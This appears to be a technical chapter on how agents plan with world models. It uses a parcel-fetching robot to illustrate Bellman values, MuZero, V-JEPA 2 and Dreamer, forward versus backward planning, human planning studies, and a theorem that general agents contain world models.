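Suppose the storeroom door was locked when the robot last looked, and colleagues unlock it during one absence in five. When the robot comes back, its model gives a probability of 0.2 that the door is unlocked. A light on the lock shows green 90% of the time when the door is unlocked and 10% of the time when it is locked. If the light is green, the probability rises to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.69.

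From its estimate of the state, the agent looks for the *H* actions that maximise

E[Σₖ *r*(*s*ₖ, *a*ₖ) + *V*(*s*′)]

The sum covers the *H* steps up to the horizon, *r* is the reward at each step, and E is the average over the outcomes the model predicts are possible, weighted by probability. The last term is the *value* of *s*′, the state after the final action. This value is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. A planner that ignores everything beyond its horizon sets this term to zero.

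### Fetching the parcel or asking for it

Suppose the lock opens with probability 0.9, the robot then grips the parcel with probability 0.9, and no other step ever fails. The eight-step plan delivers the parcel with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The robot could instead take two steps to ask a colleague, who has another way into the storeroom but forgets three requests in ten. After asking, the robot doesn't try to fetch the parcel itself. If a delivered parcel is worth 1 and nothing else matters, fetching is worth 0.81 and asking is worth 0.70, so the robot should fetch the parcel.

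The choice can change if the agent subtracts a penalty for each step. At 0.01 per step, fetching is worth 0.81 − 0.08 = 0.73 and asking 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68, so fetching is better. At 0.03 per step, fetching drops to 0.57 and asking to 0.64, so asking is better. The two are equal at a penalty of about 0.018. Changing the penalty affects how the outcomes are scored but leaves the world model's predictions the same.

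These figures are for fixed plans, in which the robot would go through all eight steps even with the door still shut. A robot that observes as it goes would notice that the lock had stuck and could then ask its colleague. To account for that possibility, the planner needs to know the value of each later situation.

### Bellman's equation

The mathematician Richard Bellman showed how to compute these values. The value of a state is what the agent gets by taking the best action there and continuing to act as well as possible afterward:

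*V*(*s*) = maxₐ [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)]

The sum runs over the states *s*′ that could follow the action. The discount factor γ, a number up to 1, makes later rewards count for less. As Zhu explains, the equation breaks one large optimisation into a series of small ones, each about a single action.

The table shows it applied to fetching the parcel, with a penalty of 0.03 per step and no discounting (γ = 1). If the lock sticks or the parcel slips out of reach, the robot asks its colleague, an action with a value of 0.64.

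| Point in the errand | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parcel in the robot's grip, three steps left | 1 − 3 × 0.03 | 0.910 |
| About to pick up the parcel | 0.9 × 0.910 + 0.1 × 0.64 − 0.03 | 0.853 |
| About to enter the storeroom | 0.853 − 0.03 | 0.823 |
| About to unlock the door | 0.9 × 0.823 + 0.1 × 0.64 − 0.03 | 0.775 |
| At the start, two steps earlier | 0.775 − 2 × 0.03 | 0.715 |

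Setting out to fetch the parcel is therefore worth about 0.71, not 0.57, which makes it better than asking the colleague at once. A planner that scores only fixed sequences would ask immediately, even if it replans after every step, because its scores don't take the replanning into account.

The calculation starts from the delivered parcel and works backward, but it passes back only values, whereas goal regression passes back the conditions that must hold. Each row still uses the model to predict forward. To evaluate unlocking the door, the robot needs the probabilities of the states that would follow.

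Bellman's equation also saves work, because the planner evaluates each state once instead of once for every sequence that leads to it. The basic errand has only 96 sensible states, but a Go board or a robot's camera view has far too many to list.

### Searching without trying everything

If a planner can't list the states, it could try every sequence of actions from the current state. With *b* actions at each step and a horizon of *H* steps, it would evaluate *b*ᴴ sequences. For the parcel robot, a ninth step would raise the total from seven billion to about 119 billion. Checking which actions are possible removes most of these sequences, but the number left still grows exponentially with the horizon.

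A learned value reduces computation by letting the planner look fewer steps ahead. If the robot with a five-step horizon adds the value of the final state to its score, it can recognise that holding the parcel in the storeroom is progress. With exact values, it would need to look only one step ahead.

Learned values are seldom exact, and a deeper search can make up for some of the error. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this with an agent that navigated a grid of four connected rooms. It searched every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth and scored the final state of each using values learned from experience. With deeper searches, it needed fewer total steps to complete 100 trips.

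*Monte Carlo tree search* saves computation by examining promising moves more deeply than others. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which uses this search with a model it learns for itself. Each simulation starts from the present position and follows moves that have looked good so far or that the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program adds it, and a network estimates its value and predicts the likeliest next moves. The program then uses that value to update its estimate for every move along the path. After the last simulation, it picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

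MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. An empty Go board has 361 points, so there are about 130,000 combinations of first move and reply. With only 800 simulations per move, MuZero played Go slightly better than AlphaZero, a program that was given the rules.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also measured how much additional search helped. In Go, MuZero matched AlphaZero's search even with ten seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. In Atari games, its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate there.

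*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model used to plan a robot arm's actions. Each action consists of seven numbers, which specify changes in the hand's position, its orientation and the opening of its gripper. Because the arm has no list of moves to search, the planner samples candidate actions. A person supplies a picture of the desired result, and an encoder turns this picture and the current camera image into *features*, long lists of numbers that summarise what each image shows. The model predicts the features that would follow each candidate action, and the planner scores the action by how close they are to those of the goal picture.

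The planner searches for a good action with the *cross-entropy method*. In each round, it draws 800 random candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the best-scoring ones, and refits the distribution to them. After ten rounds, it chooses the action at the centre of the distribution. Choosing each action takes 16 seconds on one graphics card when the planner looks one step ahead. The method is not guaranteed to find the best action, but it works with any model that can score a candidate.

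### Planning in advance

An agent can avoid a sixteen-second wait before each arm movement by planning in advance. Van Hasselt and colleagues define planning as any use of additional computation, without new data, to improve an agent's predictions or behaviour. Under this definition, the parcel robot could plan overnight by simulating thousands of errands and adjusting its policy after each, then act on that policy in the morning without searching.

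Richard Sutton's *Dyna* algorithm of 1990 learns from both real and imagined experience. The agent acts in the real world for a while and uses each observed transition to update both its world model and its policy or values. It then draws some number of imagined transitions from the model and learns from them in the same way. If that number is zero, the algorithm is model-free.

Planning in advance lets an agent choose each action with little computation, but the policy can handle only the kinds of situation and goal that the agent practised. Planning in advance may also require a more accurate model. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a shortcut that doesn't exist. An agent that uses the model only to choose its next action will try the shortcut, find that it isn't there, and gain data to correct the model, whereas an agent that trains on imagined trips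 through the shortcut learns from events that could never happen.

They also question whether this kind of training needs a learned model. An agent can store its real experiences and replay them, which is equivalent to a perfect model of the situations it has already seen. Imagined transitions that start from those same situations can hardly improve on that. In their Atari tests, Rainbow DQN, an agent that learned from replay, outscored an earlier agent trained inside a learned model, while using less experience and computation. The case for a model is therefore strongest when the agent needs to explore sequences it has never experienced.

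The Dreamer series of agents tests that case. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, reported that one version, DreamerV3, outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks without any change to its settings. It learned a model and improved its behaviour by imagining future scenarios. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to play the video game Minecraft without playing it at all during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, gave it 2,541 hours of recorded human play and trained it in three stages:

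1. A world model learned to predict the next video frames from the preceding frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate the human players and to predict when a task would earn a reward.
3. The policy practised inside the world model, with its predicted rewards as the score.

In the third stage, the model runs forward from a recorded moment while the policy chooses the actions. The program then goes back along the imagined sequence to work out how well each step turned out:

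*R*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)*v*ₜ + λ*R*ₜ₊₁]

This formula leaves out a factor that ends the sum when the task ends. The return *R* at each step combines the reward *r* with a mixture, weighted by λ, of the network's value estimate *v* and the return already computed for the next step. At the end of the sequence, the program uses the value estimate alone because there is no next step. As with Bellman's equation, the program predicts steps forward in time and then evaluates them starting from the last.

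Hafner and colleagues tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the human players made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in the world model helped Hafner's agent more on the harder tasks and also made it faster.

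However, the agent did not plan the whole route to a diamond. Its discount factor was 0.997, which halves the weight of a reward every 231 steps, or about 12 seconds of play. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so at the start of a game that reward has almost no weight. Hafner and colleagues used a fixed sequence of prompts to lead the agent through intermediate tasks. People had worked out this sequence of subgoals, and the agent learned how to achieve each one.

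Hafner, who invented Dreamer, now runs Embo, a company that wants humanoid robots to practise movements in imagined scenarios before trying them for real. Embo announced $110 million in funding in November 2026, but according to Playtech's *NVIDIA investește într-un startup care a atras 110 milioane de dolari* (2026), the company has not yet shown that its system works reliably in the real world.

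### What learned models predict

Some world models predict everything the agent will observe. Nvidia's DreamDojo generates video of the predicted results of a robot's motor commands. The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* reports that DreamDojo learned from 44,000 hours of first-person video of people and can produce ten frames per second for over a minute. People can watch such predictions and spot mistakes. But the model has to predict every visible detail, including many that don't affect the decision, and this can make planning slow. In the V-JEPA 2 experiments, planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model, took four minutes per action, even with only a tenth as many candidates as were tried with V-JEPA 2's own model.

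V-JEPA 2-AC is faster because it predicts features instead of pictures. It belongs to a family of models called JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture. Zhu points out that an encoder in this approach could give every image the same features, which the model could predict perfectly but which would be useless. V-JEPA 2-AC avoids this because its encoder was trained beforehand and stays fixed while the model learns. Dreamer 4 also predicts compressed features, but its encoder learns to keep enough information to rebuild the image.

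MuZero's model predicts even less, only the reward, the value and the likely next moves. It predicts these from a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it computes from the current position and updates for each imagined move. Training doesn't require the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

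Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined what these hidden states contain by training another network to turn them back into pictures. For positions from late in training, the pictures of Go and Gomoku boards were accurate. The Atari pictures were worse, with blurred ghosts in Ms. Pacman and no ball in Breakout, although the added network may have caused some of these errors. The pictures also got worse the further ahead the model predicted. MuZero still played well because its search corrected many of the errors, but they found that very large search trees could weaken its play.

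A model that predicts less can be less useful when the goal changes. Training a model only to predict the value of delivering parcels doesn't require it to track where the key ends up, so it may not help if someone then asks the robot for the key. A model that predicts images or general features can still be useful, because the planner only has to score its predictions differently. This is how V-JEPA 2-AC can work from a new goal picture without further training.

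Ordinary video can't teach a model to distinguish the effects of different actions, because it doesn't record which actions the people in it took. Zhu notes that a model trained on video alone averages over the actions they might have taken next.

A small amount of labelled data can fix much of this. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but included the players' actions for only 100 of them. On one standard measure of image accuracy, this gave 85% of the improvement from using all the actions, and on another it gave 100%. DreamDojo instead had its model infer "latent actions" from the changes between frames, then adapted it to a particular robot's controls.

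The model can also forecast outcomes in words. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes an agent that has a language model simulate three candidate actions on a computer, then carries out the one with the best score. These forecasts added little once the agent had a tutorial to follow.

### Robots that plan toward a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC learned the effects of a robot arm's actions from under 62 hours of video. Its developers then tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the video. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy they had fine-tuned to imitate human operators of the same type of arm, succeeded in 15% of the cup trials and 10% of the box trials. With only ten trials per task in each laboratory, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large.

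As with Dreamer 4, people supplied the subgoals. For these tasks, the planner received a picture of the object in the gripper, another of it near its destination, and the final picture. It worked toward each in turn for a set number of steps. The developers acknowledge that without the intermediate pictures, the planner would have to plan further ahead, with many more action sequences to search and less accurate predictions.

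Meta's *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) attempts the task with only the final picture. The researchers trained models of up to eight billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, and 6,692 of those hours included recorded actions. They compared the two largest models with π0-FAST and π0.5, two policies that follow written instructions.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
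| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues caution that the comparison is indirect, because the two policies received a different kind of goal and had additional training on data from this type of robot. They suspect that the policies did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in that data. The planner doesn't depend on such words, so its performance varies less across the simpler tasks. On pick-and-place, the longest task, it does much worse than π0.5.

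The simulated tests suggest why longer tasks are harder. To reach a point in open space, the arm can choose whatever movement brings the predicted image closer to the goal picture. When it pushes an object, the arm begins and ends in the same position, so it first has to move away from where the goal picture shows it. Models trained with about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations succeeded at reaching, but no model trained with fewer than about 10²² succeeded at pushing. Going around an obstacle required an amount in between.

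Zholus and colleagues found that performance improved steadily with computation when the last part of training used predictions ten steps ahead. When they trained the models on predictions only two steps ahead, smaller models often got around the obstacle better than larger ones.

Training a model for the choices it will be used to make can also help. *D-JEPA* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a feature-predicting model so that it ranks candidate actions better. On two tasks with a physical robot arm, the method raised the success rate from 64% to 81% with the same planner as V-JEPA 2-AC. In simulation, it succeeded in about 88% of attempts at a block-pushing task and 94% at a reaching task.

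Predicting images can work with very little data from the robot itself. *World Action Planner* (2026) combines a vision-language model with a world model that predicts the view from two cameras. After fine-tuning on ten exploratory recordings, the system succeeded in 70% of attempts at one task and 60% at another. The world model also correctly predicted how the robot would place a purple can in a basket, though that can was not in its fine-tuning data.

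Forecasts don't always improve a robot's choices. Dynin-Robotics, a system from Seoul National University, predicts both the next camera view and a picture of the finished task. Ralls, in *Picturing the outcome may help robots follow instructions*, reports that in simulation the system performed best with both predictions, but worse with either one alone than with neither. On four tasks with a real arm, it succeeded in 78.4% of attempts, compared with 76.9% for π0.5. It beat all its competitors only when the instructions specified the order in which to stack coloured cubes.

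## When to plan backward and when forward

A paper maze with many dead ends and only one route out is much easier to solve from the exit, because tracing backward avoids the dead ends that a person starting at the entrance keeps running into. *Why people predict backward or forward*, an essay about a set of psychology experiments, uses this example to explain why the direction of planning matters.

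The difference in search effort comes from the *branching factor*, the number of alternatives at each step. If each state allows *b*₊ actions on average and the goal is *d* steps away, a forward search considers about (*b*₊)ᵈ sequences. If an average of *b*₋ actions could have led to each state, a backward search considers about (*b*₋)ᵈ. In a maze where the path splits three ways at each of ten forks and never rejoins, a forward search faces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes, while a backward search from the exit faces only one. If the paths only merge on the way to the exit, the forward search is the one with a single route. Small differences in branching factor have a large effect over many steps. With 20 steps, two choices per step give about a million sequences, and three give about 3.5 billion.

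These counts are rough because they leave out how much computation each step takes, and because a planner that can't recognise impossible subgoals faces more branches going backward than the problem really has. They apply only to individual problems, since Suda's duality theorem shows that neither direction has an advantage across all STRIPS problems. They are also based on a planner that works equally well in both directions, but language models are generally weaker at planning backward.

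### Searching from both ends

A planner can also search both forward from the start and backward from the goal, stopping when the two searches meet. If the branching factor is *b* in both directions and each search covers half the distance, the number of sequences falls from *b*ᵈ to about 2√(*b*ᵈ). For the parcel errand, counting all 17 actions at every step, the number falls from seven billion to about 167,000.

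After four steps, the forward search has found a state in which the robot is in the storeroom holding the key, the door is unlocked and the parcel is still there. Working back four steps from the goal gives the subgoal "robot in storeroom, door open, parcel in storeroom". The state satisfies the subgoal, so the planner can join the two halves into a complete plan. This errand is too small to need a search from both ends, because a forward search that skips impossible actions and repeated states finds only ten states in its first four steps, including the starting state.

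*Front-to-End Bidirectional Heuristic Search with Near-Optimal Node Expansions* (2017) traces bidirectional search back to 1966. Its savings proved hard to achieve with *heuristics*, estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. A good heuristic already lets a one-directional search ignore most of the possibilities, so a second search has less to save. According to *Bidirectional Heuristic Search Reconsidered*, Nilsson conjectured in 1980 that a heuristic search from both ends might examine twice as many states as one from a single end. In the worst case, an early algorithm of this kind does nearly all the work of both one-directional searches.

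Researchers suggested that the results were poor either because the two searches passed each other without meeting, or because they met early and the planner then spent a long time proving that no shorter route existed.

Newer algorithms that search from both ends do better than once predicted. The prediction was that they would lose to a one-directional search whenever that search examines most of its states before the halfway point of the solution. *On Parallel External-Memory Bidirectional Search* (2024) tested this. With one type of heuristic, the condition held for 19 of 20 Towers of Hanoi problems and for every problem tested in the 15-puzzle, a game of sliding tiles, but the two-directional algorithm still examined fewer states in all of them.

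Without heuristics, the time saved by searching from both ends depends on both searches continuing to branch. *Deterministic Performance Guarantees for Bidirectional BFS on Real-World Networks* (2022) proves that if both searches keep expanding by a fixed factor over a long enough shared stretch of the route, their running time grows more slowly than the size of the network.

The sliding-tile puzzle suits this method because the player can reverse every move and the goal is one complete arrangement. When the goal is a partial description, as in the parcel errand, the planner has to check each forward state against each backward subgoal, which takes more work than looking up an exact match.

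### Learning to predict the previous step

To search backward, the parcel robot uses its table of actions. An agent that learns from experience may have only a record of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. It can use this record to train a forward model, which predicts the next state. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes two other kinds of model that it can train on the same record:

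- A *backward model* takes a state and predicts which earlier state and action probably led to it.
- An inverse model takes two successive states and predicts the action that connected them.

A backward model may look like a forward model with its inputs and outputs exchanged, but it also depends on how the agent behaved while collecting the data. Let *d*(*s*) be the fraction of the time the agent spends in state *s*, π(*a* | *s*) the probability that its policy chooses action *a* there, and *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) the probability that this action leads to *s*′. The probability that all three happen together is the product of these numbers. By Bayes' rule, dividing this product by the total probability of arriving at *s*′ gives the probability of each possible predecessor:

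*P*(*s*, *a* | *s*′) = *d*(*s*) π(*a* | *s*) *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) / *d*(*s*′)

Only *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) describes the world alone. The other terms change with the policy.

Suppose the parcel robot has just entered the hall, and its backward model has to predict which room it came from. Early in training, the robot rarely gets the storeroom door open, so it spends only 4% of its time in the storeroom and leaves for the hall at half of those moments. It spends 60% of its time in the office and leaves for the hall at 30% of those moments. The probability that it came from the storeroom is therefore 0.02 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.1. After training, it spends 30% of its time in each of the two rooms and leaves for the hall at half of those moments, so the probability is 0.5. The old backward model is now badly wrong, but a forward model would still be correct because the rooms and the robot's movements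 work as before.

*Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) shows that a backward model's predictions still depend on the agent's policy when the model is given the action the agent took, because the agent may have taken that action more often in one state than in another. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, partly avoided this problem by collecting their initial training data with a fixed policy. They consider it an open question what a backward model should predict when the policy changes.

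An outdated backward model does more harm when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. If outcomes are deterministic, the old predecessors of a state still lead to it, and the agent mainly wastes effort on situations it no longer visits. If outcomes are uncertain, the agent may combine old probabilities with new rates of visiting each state. It can then give too much weight to outcomes it now reaches more often and misjudge the action that leads to them.

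### Spreading a changed value

An agent can also use predecessors to decide which values to update after it discovers something new. Moore and Atkeson, and separately Peng and Williams, introduced *prioritized sweeping* for this purpose in 1993. The planner keeps a queue of states, ordered by how much recalculating each state's value would change it. It updates the value of the state at the top, then adds that state's predecessors to the queue, because their values depend on its value.

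Suppose the parcel robot's gripper wears out, so it now picks up the parcel successfully only 50% of the time instead of 90%. Each step still costs 0.03, and asking a colleague is still worth 0.64. The planner updates the values from the earlier errand in this order:

| Point in the errand | Old value of fetching | New value of fetching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About to pick up the parcel | 0.853 | 0.745 |
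| About to enter the storeroom | 0.823 | 0.715 |
| About to unlock the door | 0.775 | 0.678 |
| In the office with the key | 0.745 | 0.648 |
| At the start | 0.715 | 0.618 |

In the start state, fetching the parcel is now worth less than asking, so the robot should ask. The planner found this with five updates. If it had gone through the errand's 96 states in random order, it would mostly have updated states that the gripper's condition doesn't affect or whose successors it had not yet corrected.

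Pham and Dam (2026) note in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that prioritized sweeping can be several orders of magnitude more efficient than random updates. But the change spreads only one step per update, so after *K* updates it can't have reached a state more than *K* steps away. If the robot has time for only three updates before it must act, fetching still appears to be worth 0.715 at the start, and the robot sets off for the key.

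Pham and Dam estimate from the pattern of transitions how far a change should spread, and add this estimate to each state's priority. In small simulated environments where the rewards changed but the effects of actions stayed the same, their method replanned more efficiently than the standard one. Because it mostly reorders the states already waiting for an update, how much it helps depends on how the environment's states are connected.

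### Which states a bad prediction damages

Prioritized sweeping works best with accurate predecessors, which a learned model may get wrong. Training on imagined transitions can be unstable, but van Hasselt and colleagues argued in 2019 that model errors should do less damage in backward planning than in forward planning.

Suppose the robot is standing at the locked storeroom door, and its forward model wrongly predicts that walking ahead will take it inside. The robot therefore raises the value of walking into the locked door, and it will encounter that state again. Now suppose a backward model starts from the storeroom and wrongly predicts that the robot came from a balcony that doesn't exist. The robot raises the value of being on the balcony, but it will never be there, so the error may do no harm.

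This protection is only partial. The backward model could instead predict that the robot walked through the locked door from the hall, and the update would then make the value estimate for a real state less accurate. Van Hasselt and colleagues claim only that backward planning may be less prone to such errors while the model is inaccurate. Once the model is accurate, they expect both directions to be equally useful.

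They tested the idea on the grid of four connected rooms that they also used to study search depth. The agent started each trip in a random cell and had to reach a fixed goal. It learned by Q-learning, a model-free method that adjusts the value of an action after each transition. Some agents learned from transitions predicted by a forward model, some from those predicted by a backward model, and some from replays of real experience. At first, the forward model assigned equal probability to all outcomes and the backward model to all predecessors, so both could predict impossible jumps across the grid.

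When moves always worked, the agent with the backward model learned faster than the one with the forward model and at first kept up with replay. After 2,000 trips, the agent with the forward model had matched replay, while the one with the backward model was slightly worse. Van Hasselt and colleagues suspected that outdated data was responsible. An untrained agent takes long, wandering trips, so early behaviour supplies many more transitions than later behaviour, and these early transitions affect the backward model for a long time.

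In a second test, the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time, whatever action it chose. The backward model again led to faster learning, and the agent with the forward model did not settle on the best policy. But the forward model predicted the next cell and the reward separately, so it could pair a reward with the wrong cell. The result may therefore reflect this design as much as the direction of prediction.

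### A test with unreachable states

Aminmansour and colleagues tested the argument more directly in Borderworld, a 42-by-42 grid surrounded by border cells that the agent can never enter. The only reward is at the goal. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it sometimes predicted moves into the border, and they set every initial value to 1. The agent had no way to learn that the border cells' high values were false, so any method that adjusted the values of real cells toward those of border cells could draw the agent to the edge of the grid.

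The experiment compared five methods over 250,000 steps, averaging 30 runs of each. Some methods *chained* predictions, using one predicted state as the starting point for the next.

| Method | Can adjust a real state toward an imagined one | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward, one-step updates | Yes | Got stuck near the border |
| Forward, multi-step updates | Yes | Got stuck near the border |
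| Backward, one-step updates, chained | Yes | Got stuck near the border |
| Backward, one-step updates, not chained | No | Learned to reach the goal |
| Backward, multi-step updates, chained | No | Learned to reach the goal |

Predicting backward did not by itself keep false values from spreading to real states. In the method that failed, the model could start from a real cell beside the border, predict that the agent had come from inside the border, and then predict that it had entered the border from the same real cell. The update after the second prediction moved the real cell's value toward the border cell's false value. The multi-step method avoids this by adding up the predicted rewards along the chain and using the value of the real state at its end.

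Borderworld was built to expose this problem, so Aminmansour and colleagues also tested the methods on three standard tasks, using models learned from data. In Puddleworld, another navigation task, and Catcher, a video game, the three methods that failed in Borderworld did worse than Q-learning without a model, and the multi-step backward method did best. The pattern was less clear in Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole. There, every method except the multi-step forward one beat Q-learning. Backward prediction without chaining did well in Cartpole and Catcher but worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spread values too slowly.

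When the models continued to learn during the tests, the multi-step backward method still led on Puddleworld and Catcher, while results on Cartpole were closer. This supports a narrower form of van Hasselt's argument, that the important thing is to adjust values toward states the agent has really visited, which a backward model makes easier. Backward planning is still much less common than forward planning in modern agents that learn a model, according to *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

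### The shape of the environment

Even with a perfect model, the better direction can depend on how states connect. Chelu and colleagues simulated two systems with three layers of states, in which each transition led from one layer to the next. The layers shrank from 500 states to 50 to five in one system and grew from five to 50 to 500 in the other. The agent had to predict the value of each state under a fixed policy, without choosing any actions.

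Backward planning worked better than forward planning when many states led to only a few. Each discovery about a later state then affected many earlier ones, and the backward model let the agent update them all at once. These updates were also less noisy because there were only a few possible outcomes.

Forward planning worked better when few states led into many. The value of an early state was then an average over many outcomes, which a forward model could account for in a single update, while a backward model had to correct the value a little at a time, once for each outcome. When Chelu and colleagues varied the layer sizes in two-layer systems, from 500 states leading into five to five leading into 500, the advantage shifted from backward to forward planning with both true and learned models.

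They then used a 48-state maze to study how planning affected an agent's choices. Model errors generally harmed forward planning more than backward planning, including when the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell half the time. Backward planning also helped the agent find the best policy faster when the goal gave a reward only half the time. When the goal gave a reward only one time in ten, even the backward model was not accurate enough.

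The state from which planning started also mattered. After each real move, Q-learning updated the value of the state the agent had just left. Backward planning worked better when it spread that new value back from the state the agent had left, and forward planning worked better from the state it had just entered. When Chelu and colleagues turned off Q-learning, the best starting points swapped, because planning then had to make the update that Q-learning had made before.

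### Which direction people use

In 2024, Paul Sharp and colleagues published six studies in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how people choose between forward and backward prediction. According to the essay on the studies, participants first learned over many trials how likely each emoji was to lead to others. In some tasks, a few starting emojis led to many later ones, while in others many led to a few. The researchers then told participants which emojis would earn a large reward and asked them to choose the actions most likely to lead to those emojis. Participants received no feedback on these choices, so they had to rely on what they had already learned.

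The researchers varied how often each starting emoji appeared so they could tell whether people were predicting forward or backward. Suppose a trident appears in 90% of trials and leads to the reward in 20% of those, while a boat appears in 10% of trials and leads to the reward in 80% of those. A person predicting forward chooses the boat. A person predicting backward chooses the trident, because it came before the reward in 18% of all trials and the boat did in only 8%. Learned backward models go out of date because they depend on past visits in the same way.

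People's choices matched backward prediction when few emojis led to many, and forward prediction when many led to few. The same pattern appeared when participants had to plan two actions in a row. In both cases, they used the direction that required fewer predictions, even though predicting backward could favour the wrong option, as in the trident example. But researchers infer the direction from this mistake, so they can't tell from choices alone whether someone predicted forward or predicted backward and corrected for how often each emoji appeared. The essay suggests that they might need to measure brain activity.

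### Two different jobs

These results seem to contradict those of Chelu and colleagues because the two sets of studies looked at different tasks. In the human studies, people predicted backward where few states led into many, whereas Chelu and colleagues found backward planning best where many states lead into few. The people had to choose an action for a known goal, so their effort depended on how many predictions they needed to consider. The simulated agents had to update values after a discovery, so the benefit of planning backward depended on how many other values one discovery could correct.

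Two buildings show the difference. In the first, a hall leads to 20 storeroom aisles. In the second, 20 offices open onto a hall with a single storeroom.

| Building | Finding a route to a known place | Updating values after a discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hall, 20 aisles | Backward, because the hall is the only way into the right aisle | Forward, because the hall's value depends on all 20 aisles |
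| 20 offices, one storeroom | Forward, because each office has only one way to the storeroom | Backward, because a jammed storeroom door affects all 20 offices |

Sharp drew a similar distinction in an interview with Medical Xpress (2024). AI research had found that backward planning during rest improves later decisions, but for a different reason from the one his team studied. He proposed combining the two explanations in a single model and testing it on people, since the AI results came only from simulations.

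## What a capable agent's world model must contain

The planners described so far all had a world model, which people had either written for them or trained them to learn. A model-free agent learns only how to act, and some such agents now perform a wide range of tasks. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence needs nothing more. In his view, the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps observing its surroundings and reacting to them can do without an internal description. A parcel robot built this way would try the storeroom door instead of predicting whether it was locked.

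In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about agents that can achieve many different goals. They prove that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct an accurate model of its environment.

Richens and colleagues argue that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, proves far less than its title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way, and Conant and Ashby count this fixed rule as the model. But the rule could be to do the same thing in every state. If a cellar's temperature stays steadiest with the heater off, a controller that never turns the heater on would count as a model of the cellar.

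### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues start from what an agent can achieve. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the complete state, and the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other state. The parcel errand fails this last condition, because nothing in the robot's table locks the door again. From here on, we assume the robot can also lock the door when it is in the hall with the key.

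A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine by following a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible robot would deliver the parcel 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must deliver it at least 60% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works or was trained.

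For any such agent with *n* greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal. Researchers already had methods for inferring an agent's goal from its policy and a model. This theorem covers the remaining case, inferring a model from a policy and its goals.

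### How choices reveal probabilities

The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose an observer wants to know how often the storeroom lock opens when the robot turns the key, but can't try the lock. The robot is in the office, and the observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- Pick up the key as the first action, then make ten attempts at the lock, of which at most *k* succeed.
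- Move to the hall as the first action, then make ten attempts at the lock, of which more than *k* succeed.

The robot locks the door again after each success. It has unlimited time and can always return to the lock, so its chance of success depends only on the lock and on which alternative it chose with its first action. If the lock opens with probability 0.9, the chances are as follows.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Best first action |
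| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 0.070 | 0.930 | Move to the hall |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.736 | Move to the hall |
| 9 | 0.651 | 0.349 | Pick up the key |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | Pick up the key |

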